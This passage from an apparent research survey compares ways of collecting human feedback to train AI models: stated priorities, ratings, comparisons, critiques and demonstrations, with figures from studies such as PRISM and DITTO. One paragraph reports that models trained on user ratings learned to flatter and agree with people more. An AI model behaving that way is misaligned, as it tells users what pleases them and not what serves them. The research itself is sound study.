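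The measure also counts a subject's mistakes as her preferences. Suppose she writes that she always wants the higher average payment, then misreads a pair and picks the lower one. The measure marks an agent wrong for following her instruction and right if it has learned to expect such slips. This may not matter much for lotteries, but Ellis and Huang acknowledge that it would be a problem where people's statements and choices differ for a reason, such as failing to keep a plan to save.

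Lotteries also differ from one another in only a few ways. The economic model did as well as Claude by estimating little more than each subject's attitude to risk. Summaries of the landlord's letter can differ in length, tone, detail and accuracy, so the tenant's choice between two of them doesn't show which of these she was responding to.

### Seven priorities and three ways to measure them

The PRISM dataset, which pairs people's stated priorities with their ratings of AI answers, covers many more dimensions, but its participants had nothing at stake. The 1,500 participants, recruited in late 2023, first completed a survey of their priorities. They then held up to seven conversations, some about anything they liked and others about their values or a controversial topic. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible"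 to "Perfect". After each conversation, they scored the answer they had liked best on the attributes from the survey, said how much each attribute had influenced their choice, and could add comments.

Chen and colleagues used data from 1,396 of these people to test whether those who said they cared more about an attribute also rewarded it more. They compared answers only within the same conversation, and looked at seven attributes: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, creativity, diversity of viewpoints, and fit with the person's own values. Many people had scored nearly everything as important, with helpfulness averaging 90 out of 100 and factuality 89, so the researchers adjusted each person's scores to show which attributes they rated above their own average.

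The result depended on how the attributes were measured. The table uses factuality as the example. The match is how many more rating points people who ranked an attribute one standard deviation higher gave for a one-unit rise in its measure, averaged over all seven attributes.

| Measure | How it works for factuality | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Text feature | Counts numbers and capitalised words in the answer | 0.08 |
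| Blend of features | Combines 12 text features, weighted by how well they predict which answers other participants found factual | 0.42 |
| Model's reputation | Averages how factual other participants found the model that wrote the answer | 0.93 |

The third measure shows a clear link between people's stated priorities and what they reward. The first figure is too small to distinguish from zero, so a developer who used only that measure would conclude that the two are unrelated.

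A likely reason is that the text features were poor measures of what participants noticed. An answer full of numbers and names can still be wrong, and the count of these had almost no relation to how factual people found an answer. Length predicted this much better, as people tended to see longer answers as more factual. A participant who says she wants facts and then favors the answer that seems most factual to her looks inconsistent only because the measure is bad.

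People might also have rewarded models that had a good reputation for everything. Chen and colleagues checked this by pairing each priority with the wrong reputation, such as a priority on safety with a reputation for creativity, and the match disappeared. When they removed the effect of each model's general reputation for quality, a smaller match of 0.29 remained.

The third measure averages many people's opinions, so it contains less random error than a feature of one short text, an advantage that has little to do with psychology. It also describes a model rather than a single answer, so stated priorities may help a developer decide which model would suit someone, but this evidence doesn't show that they help to choose between two drafts by the same model. Even the match of 0.93 is small compared with the typical gap of 52 points between the best and worst answers in a conversation.

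### Features the survey did not mention

Length had the strongest link with ratings of any feature Chen and colleagues measured, although the survey had no question about it. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, after they controlled for the other features and the model that wrote it. Lists and headings raised ratings by 1.9 points, and phrases such as "as an AI" or "I cannot help" lowered them by 2.1 points. Cautious phrases, which they used as the text feature for safety, made no difference.

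The PRISM researchers had told the models to answer in fewer than 50 words, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues note in the follow-up study *PRISM-X* (2026). A few extra words at that length may well add something useful, so the result doesn't show that people would also prefer 900 words to 600.

Participants' comments showed who cared about length, but their priorities did not. Chen and colleagues searched the comments for requests such as "too long" or "more detail". They found that 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones. Length raised ratings less among participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations. If the pattern holds at the extreme, length would barely raise the ratings of someone who asked for brevity every time.

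The link also held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, so these requests could help predict later ratings. Oddly, requests had no detectable link with the length ratings people had just given in the same conversation. The search also missed about four-fifths of the requests a human reader would have recognised, so it is hard to say how common such wishes are.

Participants' reasons for their choices were less useful for this purpose. Participants who said they chose an answer because it was factual usually also scored it as factual, but their reasons had little to do with any feature the researchers could measure in the text. They may have reported their impressions honestly without knowing what caused them. A developer who wants to know whether length influences ratings should therefore measure length rather than rely on raters' stated reasons.

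### What personal information adds

Chen and colleagues also tried to predict which of two answers a participant would rate higher. A model that treated everyone alike was right 65.8% of the time. They then added different kinds of personal information:

- The seven priorities made no detectable improvement, in any of the four ways the researchers used them.
- Demographic details and experience with AI made predictions 0.55 percentage points worse.
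- Comments from the person's other conversations improved them by 0.13 points, or about one extra correct prediction in 770.

A better model that still treated everyone alike improved accuracy by 1.11 points. No kind of personal information came close to that.

Chen and colleagues estimate that people differ considerably in how much they reward length. If those differences follow a bell curve, about one participant in eleven would prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar answers. But the typical participant had only six conversations, which is too few to identify who these people are. The researchers' estimate of a person's tastes from half of her conversations was almost unrelated to their estimate from the other half.

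Kirk and colleagues tested personalisation more directly, by building models from PRISM data and asking the same people to judge them. In 2025 they brought back 530 participants from 52 countries and showed them the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023. Of these participants, 92% agreed that their description still reflected their preferences. This is weaker evidence of stable preferences than a new description would have been, because it is easy to agree with one's own words.

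Each participant then talked to four versions of Llama, an open model from Meta, without knowing which was which. The first was unaltered. The researchers had trained the second on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third on the same ratings with an extra component that learned each person's tastes. The fourth had no extra training but was given either the participant's demographic details alone or those details and a profile that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written from the participant's statements and past ratings.

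| Version of Llama | Picked as best after one answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the unaltered model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with a personal component | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unaltered | 22.0% | – |
| Given a text about the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from training on everyone's ratings. The personal component added about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. When Kirk and colleagues asked what people would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription, the personal component added another 10 cents, a difference that could be chance.

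The fourth version's poor result may be due to the length of its answers rather than any harm from using descriptions. Its answers were the shortest, averaging 262 characters against 355 for the trained models. Each extra 100 characters in the first answer raised the odds that a participant would pick it by 57%. Once the researchers adjusted for length, people were no longer significantly less likely to pick the fourth version than the unaltered one. The comparison also doesn't separate statements from choices, because many of the profiles drew on both.

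The trained models learned some less welcome habits from the ratings, flattering and agreeing with people more and acting more like a friend. Participants gave both habits higher ratings, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Few people would list flattery among their priorities for an AI system, so a developer who looked only at ratings could give users something they would not have asked for.

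### Readers and fiction

In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 readers about their habits, favourite genres and the qualities they look for in a text. Each reader then picked the better of two short passages 100 times. The passages came from old and modern fiction, poetry, amateur stories and AI models. Readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, so there was a lot of personal taste to learn.

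In the study's best-known comparison, a language model trained on 90 of a reader's picks predicted 75.8% of the other 10. An AI model that received her survey answers and demographic details, but none of her picks, predicted 61.4%. Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences were of limited use.

The 75.8% is probably too high. The researchers tested the model after each of 10 rounds of training and reported the round that scored best on the test picks. With only 10 picks to predict, luck can raise the best score a lot. If 10 people guessed at random, the best of them would get about 74% right on average. The rounds were not independent, so the real inflation must be smaller, but the study doesn't show how much smaller.

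Two other results avoid this problem. A simpler statistical model, also trained on 90 picks, predicted about 62% of the rest. When one AI model turned the 90 picks into a written profile and another used it to make predictions, 61.4% were correct, the same as with the survey answers. On these figures, 90 choices predicted readers' other picks about as well as a questionnaire did. Some of the accuracy in each case may come from tastes that most readers share, since an AI that knew nothing about the readers could predict the majority's pick about two-thirds of the time.

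### Abstract statements, concrete requests and choices

The lottery experiment had real stakes and few dimensions, while the PRISM studies and *LiteraryTaste* had many dimensions and no stakes, so it is hard to tell how much each difference matters. Someone who will be paid according to her instruction has a reason to write a good one, but PRISM participants had no similar reason to set the sliders carefully. If they had been choosing an assistant to use for a year, both their priorities and their ratings might have been more informative.

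A few choices were probably more useful for lotteries than for passages because lotteries differ in fewer ways. Two well-chosen lottery choices were as useful as an instruction. When Chung and colleagues gave an AI five of a reader's picks between passages, it predicted only about 56% of her other picks, fewer than it did from her survey answers. Two passages can differ in plot, period, vocabulary and narrator, and one pick doesn't show which of these mattered. A developer who can collect only a few answers about something complicated may do better to ask a question than to offer a choice.

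Questions about people's preferences should be concrete. If a tenant says she values accuracy, her assistant still has to work out what will seem accurate to her, and it may give her a longer summary that leaves out the deadline. "Always include deadlines" needs much less interpretation. Chen and colleagues found this difference for length, the only feature with enough requests for a clear test, so requests about tone or layout may not be as informative. They suggest asking people directly about length and other visible features, then testing whether the answers predict later choices.

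People request only what they think to mention. Their choices can reveal the influence of features they don't notice or wouldn't admit to, but the developer has to collect many choices and then decide which influences to keep. The tenant's choices might show that she likes deadlines and compliments. She would probably want the assistant to learn only her preference for deadlines, and the simplest way to find out is to ask her.

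People also seem to prefer being asked what they want to having it inferred. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of personalisation at 74 out of 100 when it was based on their explicit statements and judgements, and at 53 when their wishes were inferred from chat history, demographics or psychological traits.

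## Ratings and comparisons of the same AI answers

In psychology experiments, many people chose one bet and then put a higher price on the other. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports the first systematic test of whether ratings and comparisons of AI answers conflict in a similar way.

The researchers collected about 5,200 instructions and had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write five short answers to each. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, picked the better answer in each pair. Crowdworkers did both tasks for 500 of the pairs. The researchers then converted the scores into picks, so that a 5 beat a 4 and equal scores counted as a tie, and checked whether these matched the direct picks.

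The verdicts differed for 59.4% of the pairs that people judged and 58% of the 42,000 that GPT-3.5 judged. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures, but its table of results gives them in this order.)

### Ties and reversals

| Verdicts in the two formats | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite answers preferred | 14.2% | 8.9% |

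Most of the conflicts involved a tie in one format. Someone who rates two answers 6 each and then slightly prefers one of them hasn't contradicted herself, because a seven-point scale is too coarse to record a slight preference. Only the last row of the table shows true reversals, where the two formats favoured opposite answers. Reversals were still common among the pairs where both formats produced a winner, at 34% for people and 38% for GPT-3.5, compared with the 50% that coin flips would give.

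The ties arose differently for people and GPT-3.5. People could mark two answers as equally good or bad, and did so for 31% of pairs, although the form asked them to use this option sparingly. In a small check for *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators also called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. GPT-3.5 had to pick one answer. The researchers gave it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its pick changed, which happened for 47% of pairs.

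The human result is weak evidence about whether individuals contradict themselves, because 13 people rated the answers and 13 others compared them. Some of the conflict must be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues measured that disagreement by checking one annotator's comparisons against the majority verdict of three others. The two matched 62.7% of the time, counting a tie called by only one side as half a match. Counted the same way, the human ratings and comparisons in the table matched 63.1% of the time, so people using different formats agreed about as often as people using the same one. The format probably still made some difference, because the verdicts in the table combined several people's answers and should be steadier than one annotator's.

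GPT-3.5 judged the answers in both formats, so its reversals are better evidence that the format itself can change a verdict, though only for an AI judge.

### Why the verdicts differed

The researchers also asked annotators to explain their judgements of 50 pairs. For one pair, the instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". Neither answer contained a blank. One was a short question about which of the two people was better at peeling oranges, and the other was a long story that gave away its own answer. Two of the three people who compared them preferred the story, and one called the shorter answer "kind of boring in comparison". The people who scored the answers separately gave the short one 4, 4 and 5 and the story 2, 1 and 2, and listed the rules the story broke.

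The raters seem to have checked each answer against the instruction, while the people comparing answers mostly checked them against each other. This limits the advantage comparisons had in the music dictionary experiment, where people noticed a shortcoming more easily when they saw both dictionaries. A comparison exposes an omission only if the other answer doesn't share it. If both summaries of the landlord's letter leave out the deadline, the tenant may choose the one with the nicer style.

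A few examples can't show which format generally leads people to care more about accuracy. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which raters favour dense answers while people comparing answers favour accurate ones.

Conflicts were more common when the answers were close in quality. Among pairs where the scores differed, the average gap was 1.58 points when the comparison favoured the higher-scored answer and 1.28 when it favoured the lower-scored one. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds that AI judges also contradict themselves mainly on close pairs, and that the frequency of these contradictions is a poor predictor of how well a judge ranks a whole set of texts. Many reversals may therefore matter little to a developer, since the two answers are nearly equal in quality. They matter more late in training, when a reward model must choose between many similar answers from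 the same language model.

### Using each format as the test

Bansal and colleagues tested how the format affects a trained model by fitting one reward model to GPT-3.5's ratings and another to its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca generated 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People judged the selected answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, some by comparing and others by rating. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

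| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Rating | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each format favours the model trained on it. With human judges, this is clear only for comparisons, because the 0.7-point difference in the second row is too small to show it for ratings.

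The pattern was stronger when GPT-3.5 was the judge and the researchers used a different kind of reward model. The model trained on ratings won by 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 rated the answers, and lost by 43.9% to 47.3% when GPT-3.5 compared them. But GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training feedback, so these reward models had learned its tendencies in one format and were then tested on the same tendencies. A developer who trains and tests with one format of human feedback can likewise mistake a quirk of the format for an improvement.

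### Newer AI judges

More capable models still give ratings that conflict with their comparisons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models as judges of answers to 650 questions. The six answers to each question came from models of very different ability in the easy set, and from a single capable model in the hard set. GPT-5-Chat had the highest agreement between its scores and its comparisons, at 78% on easy pairs and 42% on hard ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreement was 69% and 33%.

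These were leading models in 2025, but newer ones have since overtaken them. Ties probably explain part of the drop on hard pairs, because AI judges tend to score within a narrow range. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), some judges' scores averaged between 7 and 8 out of 10 even for the answers that another AI had rejected.

### Absent, constructed and genuine preferences

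Two formats can also disagree because the annotator has no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' answers on a spectrum. At one end are non-attitudes, where annotators have no view and answer only because the task requires it. Annotators form constructed preferences on the spot from whatever stands out, so these preferences carry some information but may change with the wording. Genuine preferences stay much the same on another day or under another wording, and they predict what annotators do. A fourth category covers measurement failures, such as not reading the AI's answer.

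A single score looks the same in all four cases, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for people who had scored the same answer more than once. In the PRISM data, they found 44 instances in which someone had given two scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer to the same message. One participant had scored a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 instances as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement failures and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

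These proportions depend heavily on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could have a real preference about the content. They classed every conflict over a greeting as a non-attitude because they could think of no reason for a participant to score it so differently. One possible reason is that participants scored several answers at once, so a plain greeting could have earned a high score beside a broken answer and a middling one beside a warmer greeting. The researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the sample can't show how common such conflicts are. For PRISM as a whole, the paper gives a rate of 20% in one place and 55% in another.

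The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's scores from 0 to 100 for how harmful a request to an AI would be. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent apart from wording. A person's two scores were within 15 points in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

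For the reactor requests, the average score was 80 in one wording and 65 in the other, so the wording shifted scores in one direction, which collecting more answers would not fix. For two requests about finding security flaws in an app, many people changed their scores by a lot, but the averages were 48 and 49, so more answers would fix this kind of inconsistency.

### What happens without the inconsistent raters

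Ghafouri and colleagues then gave each rater an inconsistency ratio for each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

Inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / average variance of her scores in random groups of the same size

A ratio well below 1 means that a rater scores requests on the same theme similarly. The half of raters with the lower ratios scored requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. This figure is the gap between the two groups, although the paper's summary describes it as the shift from removing inconsistent raters. If both halves gave the same number of scores, removing the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

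In a simulation, removing these raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. The simulation drew five raters at a time and counted a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. The verdict changed for 17 requests when only the consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the inconsistent half did. Removing any half of the raters would probably change some verdicts, and removing a random half would have shown how many.

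The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency, because it compares scores for different requests. Suppose one rater scores five requests about privacy at 85, 90, 90, 95 and 90, and another scores them at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If their scores vary equally overall, the second rater has the higher ratio. She may be careless, or she may be distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones. A developer who removed her could lose one of the more careful raters.

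One objection to this approach is that people's views can be real and still depend on context. Someone who picks answer A over B in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for A, which the choice formula behind reward models can represent as a small difference in reward. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but reply that the formula can't distinguish such a person from someone who has no view, or from someone whose answers follow the wording or order of the options. These cases need different remedies. The developer can keep the weak preference, discard the answer from the person with no view, and rewrite the misleading question.

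The reply is a convincing argument for finding out which case applies. Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence can't show this, because separating the cases requires repeated questions and the two datasets contain few of them. They also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. It would produce a stricter one here, because the raters removed were more lenient, so a developer should treat removing them as a decision about values as well as data quality.

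### Distortions in both formats

Ratings and comparisons can both reward features that make an answer look good without making it more useful. Length is the clearest example. PRISM participants rated longer answers higher and picked them more often. They also favored answers with lists and headings, though less strongly.

The annotators in Bansal's study did not favour longer answers. Preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and answers that scored 7 were slightly shorter on average than answers that scored 3. All the answers were short, and many instructions set narrow tasks where extra words may not have helped. The effect of length seems to depend on the task, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount per word.

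The evidence here on confident tone comes from AI judges. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found that these judges favour wordy and authoritative answers, and more when comparing answers than when scoring them. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features that a judge likes but that don't improve the answer. This changed the verdict in about 35% of comparisons and 9% of cases where answers were scored separately.

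This doesn't necessarily make scores more trustworthy, because a score that stays at 6 when an answer becomes slightly more confident can also stay there when the answer becomes slightly more accurate. The percentages also don't show how often people would change their minds. An AI judge may have learned some human biases from its training data, but we don't know how strong those biases are.

Kirk and colleagues showed that people also reward agreement and flattery. Feng and colleagues add that annotators may favour an answer because it confirms a false belief. Changing the format is unlikely to help with this, since a person who doesn't know her belief is false will prefer the wrong answer whether she scores it or compares it with another.

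### Scale use and drift in ratings

Some distortions arise only when people rate on a scale. In Bansal's study, about 80% of answers scored above 4 out of 7. The human raters gave many of them a 7, while GPT-3.5 did so less than 5% of the time. A 7 from a generous rater may therefore mean the same as a 5 from a strict one. On average, one person's score was 1.08 points away from the average of three others, which is not much less than the typical gap between two answers with different scores. If different people rate the two answers, a difference in strictness can decide which one scores higher.

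A rater's standards can also drift. Suppose an annotator becomes more lenient after scoring many bad summaries. If she scores model A's summaries in the morning and model B's in the afternoon, B will look better than it is. Mixing the summaries in random order prevents this. Comparisons are less vulnerable because she judges both summaries together, so a general change in strictness affects both.

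Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat so that she is less likely to remember her first answer. If her second scores are usually higher than her first, her standards have drifted. If they are higher about as often as lower, she is merely unreliable.

### Order and contrast in comparisons

Comparisons have a different weakness, because the verdict can depend on which answer comes first. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students judge pairs of answers in both orders, with different students judging each order. The verdicts conflicted for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. These figures include ordinary disagreement between students, so they overstate how often one person would change her mind. The researchers also tested AI judges on 1,120 pairs, with the same model judging each pair in both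 orders. The verdicts conflicted 25% of the time for one small Gemini model and 76% for a small Llama model.

Consistently choosing the first option can distort the reward model if one system's answers always come first. Developers can prevent this by randomising the order, or by asking in both orders and treating a changed choice as a tie, as Bansal and colleagues did with GPT-3.5.

Contrast is harder to remove, because it comes from the other answer in the pair. A judge may care about accuracy when one answer contains an obvious mistake and about style when neither does. Feng and colleagues call this situational preference. They had AI judges write down their criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers, which reduced the rate of conflicting verdicts by 16%. Human annotators might also benefit from fixed criteria, but they might then ignore something important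 that the criteria leave out.

### What annotators believe about the AI

An annotator who knows that her answers will train a system may consider how capable she expects it to become. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one, so her choice may depend on how well she thinks the car will drive after training.

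Suppose the risky road earns 1 point if the car gets through and loses 1 if it crashes, while the safe road earns 0. If the car gets through with probability p, the risky road is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

An annotator who believes that p is 0.9 values the road at 0.8 and chooses it. If p is actually 0.3, the road is worth −0.4, and she has taught the car to take a road on which it will usually crash.

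To test whether such beliefs affect people's answers, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015).

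The effect was small, and neither group differed clearly from people who saw no video. The researchers analysed 46 people in each group and counted only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, so the result may not hold for less certain judgements. This is moderate evidence that beliefs about an AI can affect comparisons, but it doesn't show that those beliefs usually distort comparisons much.

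A simulation measured how much wrong beliefs could worsen a trained agent's performance. Simulated annotators compared routes across a grid with a goal and a cliff, for an agent that sometimes moved at random. The table shows the trained agent's average return.

| Chance of a random move | Annotator assumes the true chance | Annotator assumes no random moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 3.1 |
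| 30% | −3.7 | −4.1 |
| 50% | −7.4 | −8.5 |

Accurate beliefs about the agent usually helped, though not when it had a 10% chance of moving at random. Underestimating the agent could lower its return much more than overestimating it. When the agent never moved at random but the annotator assumed a 30% chance, the agent's return fell from 7.9 to 1.7. Annotators who base their impressions on older, weaker AI models might make this mistake.

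The same could happen with text. An annotator may prefer a summary that says "check the letter for the deadline" to one that gives the correct date, because she expects the assistant to get dates wrong in future. Her choice would then be useful for training an unreliable assistant, but a poor guide to which summary the tenant would rather have. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling annotators about the AI's known limits, or regularly showing them what its latest version can do.

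### Changing how annotators answer

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) changed how people answered so that their answers would fit the algorithm's assumptions, whereas developers usually try to fit the reward model to the way people answer. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle on a grid, where each move subtracted 1 point, each coin added 1 and reaching the goal added 50.

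An algorithm can assume that people judge such clips by partial return, the number of points earned within the clip, or by regret, the number of points the vehicle's decisions lose compared with the best possible ones. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal, so driving straight there would earn 40 points in total.

| Clip | Points in the clip | Best total still possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
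| Three moves away from the goal, collecting two coins | −1 | 36 | 4 |
| Three moves towards the goal | −3 | 40 | 0 |

A person who judges by partial return picks the first clip, while one who judges by regret picks the second. If the algorithm assumes the wrong rule, it will wrongly infer what the person wants.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to influence people's answers. Showing people each clip's partial return or regret brought their answers closer to that measure, and so did teaching them to calculate it. Changing the question had a weaker effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards partial return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not move them significantly towards regret. The teaching and wording experiments had only 9 or 10 people in each group.

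The learned reward function usually improved as well. However, people trained to judge by partial return followed the rule closely, but the algorithm learned a worse goal from their answers than from those of people without this training. The researchers think that such answers left too much of the goal undetermined. Answers that better fit an algorithm's assumptions are therefore not always more informative.

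Whether these methods correct an error or replace the person's view depends partly on whose goal it is. The researchers taught all participants the points for each object, so the goal had a right answer and there was no personal preference to overwrite. When the algorithm recovered the points more accurately, the intervention had corrected a misunderstanding between the person and the algorithm, though not necessarily a mistake by the person. Without any training, people's answers already fitted regret better than partial return, so a developer who assumed partial return could have changed the algorithm instead.

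The same methods could do more harm when applied to people's own preferences. If a developer tells the tenant to judge summaries by accuracy alone, she may pick one that is correct but too dense for her flatmate to read. Her answers would become more consistent and easier to predict, but would leave out something she cares about. Telling her that one summary has the wrong date would instead give her a fact and let her decide how much it matters.

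The same distinction applies to beliefs about the AI. Accurate information about how often a car crashes improves an annotator's judgement, while a video of one unusual crash may mislead her. A developer can check for this by training one model on annotators' answers from before the intervention and another on their answers from after it, then having the same annotators use both without knowing which is which. If they prefer the model trained on their earlier answers, the intervention has probably made their answers more consistent but less true to what they wanted.

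## Demonstrations and written critiques in training language models

If every summary of the landlord's letter omits the deadline, the tenant can't supply it by rating or comparing the summaries, but she can write her own summary or point out that the deadline is missing. There are several ways the developer can then use her text to train the model.

### One answer, three kinds of training

Suppose the assistant writes, "Your landlord is repairing the roof. The work will probably take six weeks." The tenant writes a better version: "Roof repairs, about six weeks. Object by 14 March."

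A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. To train it on a demonstration, the developer adjusts the model to make the tenant's tokens more probable, which reduces

Penalty = −Σ ln p(token, given the letter and the tokens before it)

If the model gives "14" a probability of 0.2 after "Object by", that token adds 1.61 to the penalty, compared with 0.22 at a probability of 0.8. The formula counts every token equally, so the model learns the tenant's clipped style along with the deadline, whether or not she cares about it.

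If she writes a critique instead, such as "you left out the deadline, and the first sentence adds nothing", the developer can give it to a language model, along with the letter and the draft, and have the model write several revisions. One might be, "The roof repairs will probably take six weeks. You have until 14 March to object." The developer or another model picks the revision that best follows the critique, and the assistant learns to imitate it. The assistant sees the letter during this training but not the critique, because it has to learn to include deadlines without a reminder.

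The developer can also turn the critique into a reward. A model reads the critique and gives each token in the answer a mark, δ. Tokens in the sentence that "adds nothing" get −1, tokens in any part the critique praises get +1, and the rest get 0. In its simplest form, training then changes the assistant in the direction

Σ δ × ∇ ln p(token)

where ∇ ln p(token) is the change that would make that token more probable, and a mark of −1 reverses it. A single score for the whole answer would not show which sentence was at fault. But the missing deadline has no tokens to mark. The assistant can learn to include it only if a later attempt happens to mention it and earns a +1 there.

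### Demonstrations and comparisons in InstructGPT

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 13,000 demonstrations and then rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues built several training examples from some of the annotators' instructions, so the demonstrations came from fewer separate pieces of writing. Annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the rankings produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

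Annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model trained on the demonstrations alone 73.4% of the time. This large gain doesn't show that a model learns more from comparisons than from demonstrations, because the comparisons were additional data and covered more prompts. The prompts also had different sources: annotators had invented them for 89% of the demonstrations, while customers had written 80% of those for the comparisons and all of those in the test. If the annotators had spent the extra hours writing demonstrations for customers' prompts, the gap might have been smaller.

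The imitation penalty was also a poor guide to quality. After one pass through the demonstrations, the model began to get worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, but people liked its answers better after further passes, so the researchers trained it for 16. They then chose the final version using the reward model, which was trained on comparisons, so even the "demonstrations only" model depended partly on comparisons.

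### A handful of personal demonstrations

Few people would write thousands of demonstrations for their own assistant. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) describes DITTO, a method that needs fewer than ten demonstrations.

DITTO turns each demonstration into many comparisons. The model first trains briefly to imitate the demonstrations, then writes its own answers to the same prompts. The algorithm assumes that the person who wrote the demonstrations would prefer them to any of these answers, so ten answers to each of seven prompts provide 70 comparisons without more work from her. The model trains on these comparisons, writes new answers, and repeats the process. Most of the comparisons pair a demonstration with one of the model's current answers, and another 20% pair one with an older answer. The remaining 10% pair a newer answer with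 an older one and treat the newer one as better, on the assumption that the model is improving.

The researchers first tested DITTO on 20 writers' emails, blog posts and news articles, with seven texts from each writer. GPT-4 judged which of two generated texts was closer to the writer's own work. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with other methods, and plain imitation of the same texts won about 65%. GPT-4 won about 59% when given the texts as examples in its prompt, even though it is much larger than Mistral 7B, the model DITTO ran on. On the emails and blog posts, DITTO's lead over GPT-4 with examples could be due to chance.

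They then recruited 16 people, many of them PhD students with experience writing prompts. Each participant named four emails they might need to write and gave two demonstrations each for two of them. Participants later compared emails for the other two tasks, without knowing which method had produced which.

| Method | Contests won |
|---|---|
| DITTO, from four demonstrations | 68.8% |
| Imitation of the four demonstrations | 55.5% |
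| GPT-4 with the demonstrations as examples | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant had refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with only the task | 27.3% |

The participants judged emails for their own tasks, which is closer to real use than most annotation, though they didn't have to send the emails they picked. Even for their own tasks, they found it hard to describe what they wanted in a prompt. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may be better at copying a style from examples, so DITTO's lead over prompting may have shrunk.

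Shaikh and colleagues also report that training on four demonstrations worked better than training on 500 comparisons. One of the researchers wrote the demonstrations and then judged 500 pairs of outputs. When the pairs came from the original model, training on all 500 did not bring it close to DITTO's result, probably because neither email in a pair resembled what the researcher wanted. If both emails open with "I hope this message finds you well," choosing between them can't teach the model to leave that out.

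This is weak evidence of how many pairwise judgments a demonstration is worth. It comes from one person, who helped design the method, and each win rate rests on 20 pairs. The researcher also judged pairs from a model already trained to imitate the demonstrations, and still needed more than 500 pairs to match DITTO. But that model had learned from both demonstrations and judgments, so the result mainly shows that DITTO makes good use of demonstrations.

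### How demonstrations mislead

DITTO assumes that people write better answers than the model does. If the tenant gets the date wrong, the algorithm will rank her summary above every model attempt with the right date, so one mistake produces dozens of false comparisons. Plain imitation has a similar weakness because it can at best match the writer. Shaikh and colleagues prove that DITTO can do better than the writer if, roughly speaking, her demonstrations fall further short of the ideal than the algorithm's own errors do. A developer can't check this condition without already knowing the ideal.

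A company can hire better writers. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, graded applicants' answers to sensitive prompts from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of about 6. A personal assistant, however, has to learn from its owner. Current models already write fluently, so the tenant's summary is probably more useful as evidence of her tone and needs than as an example of good writing.

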